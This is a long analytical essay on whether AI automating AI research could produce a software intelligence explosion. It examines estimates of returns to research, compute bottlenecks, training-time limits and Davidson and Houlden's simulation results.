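The factor of 9/16 comes from two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI's researchers used models of many sizes and found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI researchers held performance fixed and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden treat the difference as a measure of how much easier progress is when researchers can keep moving to new scales of hardware. This is better than a guess, though the studies also differed in data and methods.

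The final figure of 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large increases and large reductions nearly cancel. If Davidson and Houlden had applied the same proportional adjustments to the chess estimate, they would have ended at about 0.7. Starting from the estimate for SAT solvers would have given about 3.

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and put the probability that progress initially accelerates at about 60 percent. They treat equal proportional changes in r as equally likely, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2, and 58 percent of the probability lies above 1. Higher limits would raise this probability, and lower limits would reduce it.

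### Estimates for language models

Language models are a better guide to future AI research than image recognition or chess, but the data on them are not much better. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI applied the Bayesian method to language models, using published papers on language processing to measure effort. The central estimate was higher than for computer vision, and the entire 90 percent interval was above 1. They nonetheless argued that both the data and the model behind such estimates were flawed.

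Counting only papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which owe a great deal to computer vision research. Adding all computer vision papers would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language models. Counting only the staff and computing power of AI companies would leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise the estimate of r.

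For output, the researchers had only an average rate of software improvement, so they assumed the rate was constant. That may be wrong if, for example, the arrival of reasoning models sped up progress.

The model itself has limitations that better data would not fix. Economists developed the growth law for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion, research effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law also has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it allows almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

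The Epoch researchers also calculated r a different way, using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third, based on how companies divide their spending. This gives an r of a little under 1. Counting only staff would give 1.3.

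On fixed hardware, only the labour part of research effort can keep growing. In the researchers' simplest model, this reduces the relevant return to about a third, although the size of the reduction depends on how well labour can replace computing power.

Other forecasters have used different inputs. One calculation in an online discussion assumed that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, labour grows 1.6-fold and computing power grows fourfold, and it gave computing power 40 percent of the weight. These figures give an r of 1.3 to 1.7, or 0.8 to 1.0 after the reduction for fixed hardware. The two calculations use similar estimates of the speed of software progress but different estimates of how much labour and computing power contributed to it.

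The speed is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares several newer estimates, whose central values range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Its best guess, including improvements made after the main training run, is about 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The table shows what these rates would imply if research effort grew as in the OpenAI calculation, before any reduction for fixed hardware.

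| Software improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 |

If estimates of r use the ratio of growth rates, moving from a 3-fold to a 10-fold gain would roughly double them, because these gains are 1.6 and 3.3 doublings. The increase would be smaller if progress had only recently reached the higher rate and research effort had sped up as well. The author writes that the move should raise estimates of r several times over, which is too much for estimates made this way.

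A tenfold annual rate is also hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms have visibly changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs and came out almost six years apart, so the rate would imply a roughly millionfold gain in efficiency between them. The author thinks better training data account for much of the gain. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data and also train models on the output of other models. A small model that learns from a larger one can look extremely efficient if nobody counts the computing power that went into the larger one.

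This affects r in two ways. Some of the measured improvement may not be available to AI that has to surpass every existing model, because it would have no better model to learn from. The people who write and check training data also do a kind of research work, but they aren't included in counts of papers or of AI companies' staff. Leaving out this fast-growing group makes research effort seem to grow more slowly than it does, so the estimate of r comes out too high.

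The Epoch researchers who criticised the data and the model concluded that experiments would be more useful than further analysis of the same records. One could train models on old and new data with the algorithms fixed, to measure how much of the progress came from data. One could also randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Randomisation would avoid a basic problem with the historical record, in which people, computing power and software all grew together.

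### Algorithms that work better at scale

Some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from running a few good algorithms on more hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without certain innovations. They measured how much each innovation reduced the computing power a model needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced it by less than half, and all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten combined.

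They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a better level, which took more computing power to reach. Its advantage grew with scale, while the other changes they tested gave roughly the same percentage saving at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the computing power that developers typically used for notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier study. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of their total came from two innovations whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

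If this is right, dividing software growth by research growth counts gains that came from hardware as returns to research. Suppose measured efficiency doubles four times while cumulative research effort doubles twice, so r appears to be 2. If three of the four doublings came from using an existing algorithm at a larger scale, they would not have happened on fixed hardware. Research would then have produced only one doubling, and r would be 0.5.

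Estimates of r also depend on the baseline used to measure efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of "mixture of experts" models, in which only part of the model runs at a time, and assume that they are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale. As these models get larger, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays the same. If research effort doubled every year, r would be 0.7 with LSTMs as the baseline and 0 with ordinary Transformers.

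For a software intelligence explosion, the comparison with current models on the same hardware is more relevant. The feedback loop requires new software that gets more out of the hardware than existing software does, and a growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't provide that.

Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16 already allows for some of this, but the reduction may need to be larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs, of about 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold. That is 37 percent as many doublings as their 3,360-fold estimate. Replacing 9/16 with 0.37 would lower Davidson and Houlden's median r from 1.2 to about 0.8. This check is rough, because an AI company would hold its hardware fixed at a vastly larger scale, where a new algorithm might bring much larger gains.

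The 2023 estimate also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer for the LSTMs, to 1.3 × 10²² operations. Over that range, a small error in how fast the Transformer's advantage grows would have a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, and their study stops at innovations from 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress in reasoning models. Epoch AI's article notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

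Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* provides some further evidence that scale matters. It reports that the algorithmic improvements with the largest benefits at scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Together with Gundlach and colleagues' results, this is a good reason to think that historical estimates of r are too high for fixed hardware, though it does not establish by how much.

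### The acceleration of 2026

AI progress sped up in 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

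OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

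This is strong evidence that progress accelerated, but it does not determine r, because r also depends on how much research went into the progress. Suppose software doubles four times in a year. If cumulative research effort doubled once, r is 4. But if uncounted work by AI made cumulative effort double four times, r is only 1, and the same progress is not evidence that software would keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

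Four doublings of cumulative effort in one year would require 15 times as much research in that year as in all previous years combined. Smaller omissions also matter, since r would be 2 instead of 4 if AI's contribution made cumulative effort double twice instead of once. Counts of staff or published papers leave out all of this contribution, so they undercount effort by more as AI does more of the work.

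Asking staff how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to fill the gap. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing may have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much research speeds up as models improve has a similar weakness, since it uses engineers' self-reported gains.

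Pretraining loss depends on computing power and training data as well as algorithms. To measure software growth, researchers would have to remove the effect of extra hardware and then convert the remaining improvement into doublings of efficiency. Therefore, if loss falls seven times as fast, software is not necessarily doubling seven times as fast.

A jump in research effort can speed up progress even when r is below 1. In 2026 AI companies were automating more of their research and adding computing power, and either change could have sped up progress without r being above 1.

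A good measurement of research effort would make the acceleration much more informative about r. Suppose that software improves 16-fold over a year and is improving twice as fast at the end as at the start. If λ is 1, research effort must rise 8-fold under the growth law when r is 2, 32-fold when r is 1, and 512-fold when r is 0.5. A measured increase of 10-fold would imply an r of about 1.7.

The simple ratio would instead give 1.2, which is four doublings of software divided by the 3.3 doublings in a 10-fold increase in effort. The simple ratio overestimates r when progress is slowing, as it did for Stockfish, and underestimates it when progress is speeding up. To use the events of 2026 as evidence about r, researchers would need to know how much effective research people and AI did together, including the contribution of extra computing power, and how much software improved on the same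 hardware.

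## Fixed computing power and the bottleneck objection

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Much of AI research consists of training models with new methods and measuring the results, which uses computing power. If the number of researchers multiplies while computing power stays fixed, they may have to wait for experiments.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after a little over a year. Research effort on chips took about four decades to grow that much. But the calculation covers only the cognitive side of research, and artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

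The critics use the same basic arithmetic as Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with nine spent on planning, programming and analysis and one on running an experiment. If AI does the nine weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks and is 5.3 times as fast overall. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.09 weeks and is 9.2 times as fast. Because the experiment still takes a week, the total speed-up can never exceed tenfold. Running more projects side by side does not help if experiments already use all the chips.

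Even a tenfold speed-up would not last, because once extra labour stops helping, research effort stays constant while improvements keep getting harder to find. If r is 2 and λ is 1, a hundredfold improvement in software makes each further percentage gain ten times as hard, which returns progress to its original pace.

This arithmetic assumes that a project needs the same experiment however much thought goes into it. Researchers with more time to think might manage with a smaller experiment or none. Economists allow for this by using a function that specifies how well one input can replace another.

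### A production function with a ceiling

The usual choice is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

E = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is research effort, L is cognitive labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and α is the weight of computing power. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how well labour and computing power substitute for each other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and each input limits what the other can achieve.

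Tom Davidson applies this function to AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought. He sets K to 1 and gives both inputs equal weight, so E = (0.5 + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ). When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so E approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, 1/ρ is −5 and the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times the original effort. The table shows how quickly research effort approaches its ceiling.

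| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

At ρ = 0 the function becomes a product of powers (the Cobb-Douglas form), and the ceiling disappears. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this form for research in general, with an exponent of 0.7 on cognitive labour because labour accounts for about 70 percent of US research spending. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour then raises research effort 126-fold, even if physical inputs stay fixed.

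The weights matter a great deal, although Davidson treats them as less important than ρ. The OpenAI-based estimate of r gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, which lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

The ceiling also overstates the prospects for acceleration. Acceleration requires γ × r to exceed 1, and in this function γ falls as labour grows. With equal weights, a 1 percent increase in labour at first raises research effort by 0.5 percent. At ρ = −0.2, after labour has grown a thousandfold, the same increase raises effort by only 0.2 percent. If λ is 1 and labour grows in proportion to software, progress accelerates only until labour has multiplied by (r − 1)^(−1/ρ), where r is the return to labour and computing power combined.

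With r = 3 and ρ = −0.2, that point comes when labour has grown 32-fold. Research effort is then 4.2 times its original level, but improvements are 3.2 times as hard to find, so progress is only a third faster than at the start. If r is 2 or less, progress never accelerates. A sudden thousandfold increase in labour when AI takes over would make progress about ten times faster, but progress would then start to slow unless r was above 5.

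Researchers at Epoch AI made a similar objection, which Davidson quotes. They took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that a software feedback loop would fizzle before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. One possible derivation uses the formula above, by which acceleration at r = 3 and ρ = −0.4 ends after a 5.7-fold improvement.

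### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research instead of borrowing a figure from manufacturing. They collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company should use σ percent more computing power per employee. When σ is above 1, the inputs are good substitutes, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on whichever input gets relatively cheaper.

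In the baseline version, the inputs are labour and raw computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, fixed computing power does not prevent an explosion as long as r is above 1.

Their alternative version replaces raw computing power with the number of "near-frontier" experiments, meaning experiments about as large as the company's main training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, as they would if labour could not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically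 indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year, nine times as much as the final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

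The assumption is a particular problem for the alternative version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. The estimate then depends entirely on whether headcounts responded to relative prices after adjusting for the size of training runs, which is weak evidence about how well researchers can do without large experiments.

The baseline result also depends on how computing power is priced. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price differently, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error. In their model, if σ is below 1, growth can explode without limit only if improvements get easier to find as software improves. They consider that condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

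That condition concerns the very long run. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 gives a ceiling of more than 250, so software could improve a great deal before the shortage of experiments stopped it. Whether σ is just above or just below 1 therefore matters less than whether it is near 1 or near zero.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

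### Cheaper, smaller and better experiments

One of Davidson's replies is that the computing power needed for an experiment can fall. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Eth and Davidson imagine software so efficient that a laptop could train a model on the scale of GPT-3. As software improved, labour and experiments would grow together, and no input would be fixed. In the production function, multiplying both L and K by the software level multiplies research effort by the same factor, so γ is 1 and the bottleneck disappears.

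Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same computing power if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain informative. If researchers always have to test ideas near the frontier, the number of experiments doesn't grow, because better algorithms raise the frontier too. A company that spends a hundredth of its computing power on each experiment can run only a hundred of them, however efficient its software becomes. Chan and colleagues judge that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but they say nobody yet knows whether they do.

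Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments cannot have been a tight bottleneck so far. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts against an elasticity near zero. But part of the measured progress may have come from running existing algorithms at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so progress from software research alone may have slowed more than the measurements suggest.

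Smaller experiments could stretch a fixed supply of chips. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If every experiment could shrink that much, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain from extrapolating from smaller models does not change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. For the number of experiments to keep pace with growing labour, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of a full training run, which is harder if the most valuable algorithms show their advantage only at large scale.

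The case for better experimental design has a similar limit. Abundant AI labour could remove bugs before a run starts, choose more promising ideas, stop uninformative runs early and analyse each result more thoroughly. These gains are plausible, and there are fewer opportunities for them in washing-machine factories, Davidson's example from manufacturing. But once AI has eliminated most of the waste, each experiment can provide only so much information, so better design raises the limit on progress without showing that no limit exists.

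Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the ceiling is below thirtyfold, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His evidence includes a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. The median guess was six times, about the maximum speed-up possible at ρ = −0.4. If the guess is even roughly right, the manufacturing figure is too pessimistic for AI research, though the survey was very small.

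He also argues that economists usually measure ρ when the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing estimates, but it is an equally good reason to distrust a ρ of zero. He adds that long-run estimates tend to be closer to zero because companies reorganise production around the cheaper input, and that fast-thinking AI could do this within weeks. It could do so only if it could find a new way of working without many experiments.

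Finally, AI might improve through prompting, fine-tuning or the tools around a model, none of which needs large experiments. If even one of these routes allows enough progress, it doesn't matter whether the others do. But each may soon reach its own limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes that initially cost the same. If AI makes one almost free but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. They expect this kind of progress to come in temporary "growth spurts".

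Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite computing bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Whether one happens can depend on where ρ falls within his range, though he thinks such differences matter little in the early stages. If software doubles every six months before AI takes over, and r is 3, then at ρ = −0.2 even unlimited labour from the first day would need about three years to produce that increase. At ρ = −0.1, where the ceiling is 1,024, it could take as little as five weeks.

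### The time training takes

Even with enough computing power, a new model takes time to train. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation required a three-month run and improved on the last by 10 percent, a hundredfold improvement would take 49 runs, or a little over 12 years. If each generation were ten times better than the last, it would take two runs. A fixed training time therefore severely limits progress only if each generation's gain is modest.

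Training time can also shrink. Eth and Davidson imagine an AI company whose training runs take two months and whose training efficiency rises 30-fold. The company could use a factor of three to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If each run took a third as long as the one before, the runs would last two months, 20 days, about a week and so on, for a total of no more than three months.

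To reach this speed, about a third of the doublings in efficiency have to go into shorter training runs. If only the rest increase research effort, γ is 0.68, and r has to be above 1.5 for progress to accelerate. Shortening the runs more gradually would use a smaller share of the doublings. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, which is reasonable if runs can keep getting shorter.

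Companies could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround but say it is unclear how far it can go. Other research steps may also have to happen one after another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* presents such limits as a reason to expect a later explosion than the standard model predicts.

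### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI and economic growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such steps "weak links" and argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of them.

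Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study weak links in US economic history. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks to the faster-improving input. In slides for a January talk, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 2 percent of the remaining tasks have become automated each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks would take 34 years, and nine-tenths would take 114. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that the resulting forecasts put output only 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

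Such forecasts are of little use for predicting how soon AI could take over AI research, which is already being automated much faster. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If 2 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year, a comparable increase would have taken about 14 years.

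But automating the human tasks would not remove the shortage of chips. Tadepalli's model of human bottlenecks explicitly leaves out computing power for experiments. According to a Princeton (2026) summary of Jones and Tonetti's work, automation can also spread capital thin. AI companies face this problem because automated researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

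In practice, companies would not have to keep their hardware fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds a loop in which higher output pays for further research, alongside the loop in which advances in one research field help others. Growth might therefore explode even if software progress alone could not sustain an explosion. But new chips and data centres take longer to build than new software takes to develop, so this would be a different and probably slower explosion.

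### A defeater or a low return

Unlike these models, Chalmers treats a shortage of resources as a defeater. His premises hold only in the absence of defeaters, so a shortage of chips could prevent an explosion without making any premise false. In the production function, the same shortage lowers γ, and in many estimates it also lowers r, so it becomes part of the returns to research.

Suppose an AI at level 100 can create one at level 110 with a certain stock of chips, and an AI at level 200 can create one at level 220 with twice as many chips but only level 210 with the same number. The proportionality premise then holds if designers' resources grow with their ability, but fails if their resources stay fixed. Chalmers does not specify which case he means, even in his footnote on scarce resources.

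Evidence that labour cannot replace experiments would count against a software intelligence explosion, but not necessarily against the proportionality premise, because better AI might still be a proportionally better designer whenever it had proportionally more chips. The returns-to-research models are more useful for forecasting, because anyone who uses them to predict an explosion on fixed hardware must estimate the effect of limited computing power rather than ignore it.

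## How much growth the argument needs and for how long

Estimates of r come from existing software, but an intelligence explosion would involve software more advanced than any yet built. Even a reliable estimate above 1 shows only that progress would start to accelerate. Thorstad's complaint that the Turing example covers a single moment applies here too.

Ord shows that, unless one assumes a particular growth law, measured returns above 1 are only limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 only limited evidence against it. This is because whether growth becomes infinite depends on the returns at every level, and strong returns over one range can compensate for weak returns over another.

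Most forecasts don't require infinite growth. They require estimates of how far software can improve before r falls below 1 and how fast progress is when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden try to provide both.

### Returns that fall to zero

With a constant r, the growth law has no upper limit. Davidson and Houlden add one, the "effective limit", at which no further improvement in software is possible on the available hardware. They subtract the same amount from r each time the software level doubles, so that r is zero at the limit. If r starts at r₀ and the limit is N doublings away, then after n doublings

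r = r₀ × (1 − n/N)

Progress accelerates until r falls to 1, which happens when software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance, counted in doublings. That fraction is one-sixth if r starts at 1.2, 58 percent if it starts at 2.4, and 72 percent if it starts at 3.6.

Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The exponent p replaces λ in the growth law because computing power for experiments stays fixed and only labour grows. Davidson and Houlden's central value for p is 0.3, so at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the last.

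They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so one year of overall progress equals eight software doublings. Their central estimate puts the limit 11 such years away, or 88 doublings. If r starts at 1.2, acceleration ends after about 15 doublings, when progress is only a third faster than at the start.

This result depends heavily on how r falls. Davidson and Houlden say that returns might start to worsen while software is still far from its limit, perhaps because large gains require huge experiments, or might stay near their current value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. If r stayed at 1.2 for the first 80 doublings, progress would end up 16 times as fast as at the start. There are no data to show which path is right.

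### How far away the limits are

To estimate the distance, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They assume that a human lifetime of learning requires about 10²⁴ operations and that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient. Since both figures are uncertain, they use a range of 100 to a million for this ratio.

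They then ask how much better than human learning an ideal process could be, and list seven possible gains.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
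| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the widest range. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter, the brain has about 10¹⁴ parameters but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. The rule implies that a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computing power. Davidson and Houlden call this a naive extrapolation and accept that the best balance of parameters and data for a brain may be completely different.

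Multiplying the low ends of the seven ranges gives a gain of about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and multiplying the high ends gives fourteen. The paper lowers the upper figure to ten because fourteen seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of six to sixteen.

Nobody has observed improvements this large. According to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose about a hundredfold in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Larger gains may still be possible, but the estimate depends on an analogy with the brain rather than a trend in software.

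The practical limit may also be closer. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of a particular approach. Even the best neural network may fall far short of what other algorithms could do with the same computing power, and training data may lack the information needed for some skills. An explosion could stop at one of these limits even though r, measured against some ideal program, still seemed to have far to fall.

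### The other inputs

The simulation draws four inputs at random from the ranges below. It treats equal proportional changes as equally likely for every input except the distance to the limits.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Small surveys, rough calculations and judgement |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Computer vision data and mostly judgemental adjustments |
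| Distance to limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Mostly guesswork |
| p, the returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumption |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over research, compared with its pace in 2020–2024. In one survey, five researchers estimated that AI progress overall would speed up fivefold on average, which implies a tenfold speed-up for software if software accounts for half of progress. Their estimates of the separate sources of the speed-up implied a 28-fold figure.

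Another estimate was 21-fold, based partly on how much researchers thought a shortage of computing power would slow them down. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below all of these estimates, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

The three-month doubling time for software is also partly a judgement. Measurements of training efficiency gave eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shortened this to six to include improvements made after training, and then to three because they think more capable models are worth more than extra copies. They also assume that labour and computing power substitute for each other well enough that research effort can grow without limit (ρ = 0 in the production function), a value their critics dispute.

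### What the simulation finds

The table gives the probability that software alone produces a given amount of progress within a given time.

| Progress at recent overall rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the figures for one year to 60 and 20 percent and advise against reading them more precisely. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major paradigm change or efficiency gains of about 30 orders of magnitude.

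The 60 percent estimate depends less on acceleration than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. Fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to progress six times as fast as before, because software normally provides only half the total. In Davidson and Houlden's distribution, the initial speed-up has a 60 percent chance of being at least sixfold. If progress held its initial pace for a year, with no acceleration or limit, the probability of three years' progress would therefore also be 60 percent, and the probability of ten years' progress would be 17 percent. Over a year, the simulations in which progress speeds up roughly offset those in which it slows down.

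Acceleration matters more over four months. At a steady pace, the chance of three years' progress in that time would be 21 percent instead of 41, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

The next table gives the years of overall progress that software would produce in the first year after AI takes over. The figures come from the model's equations, using median values for p and the distance to the limits.

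| Initial speed-up | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 times | 1.5 | 4.4 | about 10 |
| 32 times | 2.4 | 6.7 | about 10 |

In the median case, the feedback loop adds only 0.4 years to the 4 years that a steady eightfold speed-up would provide. With r at 2.4, software nears its limit within the year, so a larger initial speed-up hardly changes the total.

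When Davidson and Houlden allowed for the time needed to retrain models, their results barely changed. When they instead let AI's contribution build up gradually over five years, the probability of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 60 percent, but the probability of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 percent. They attribute the increase to that version starting from less advanced software, where the values for r and the distance to the limits are more favourable.

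Events so far fit the gradual version better. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI's help, which suggests that some of the speed-up has come before full automation. Some of the easy improvements may already have been made as well.

### Weak and strong hypotheses

In July 2025, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson posted *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other recent sceptics. The abstract describes the singularity hypothesis as predicting rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, and distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. It says that the weak version is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety as the strong one, but that the arguments for it are considerably more forceful and the objections to it significantly less compelling. The paper also defends the strong version,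 using evidence from machine learning and a model of when "strong growth" would occur.

The weak version that Thorstad described to Into AI Safety, though he named no paper, lacks both the accelerating growth and the vast superiority over humans. The difference is then roughly this:

- **Strong:** once AI does AI research, its capabilities grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond human ones.
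- **Weak:** once AI does AI research, its capabilities rise a great deal in a short time, whether or not growth accelerates or goes that far.

Other writers use different thresholds. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for infinite growth in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases in which AI is enough to speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. Self-sustaining acceleration shares the accelerating growth in the claim Thorstad disputes, but does not imply that AI will reach orders of magnitude beyond humans.

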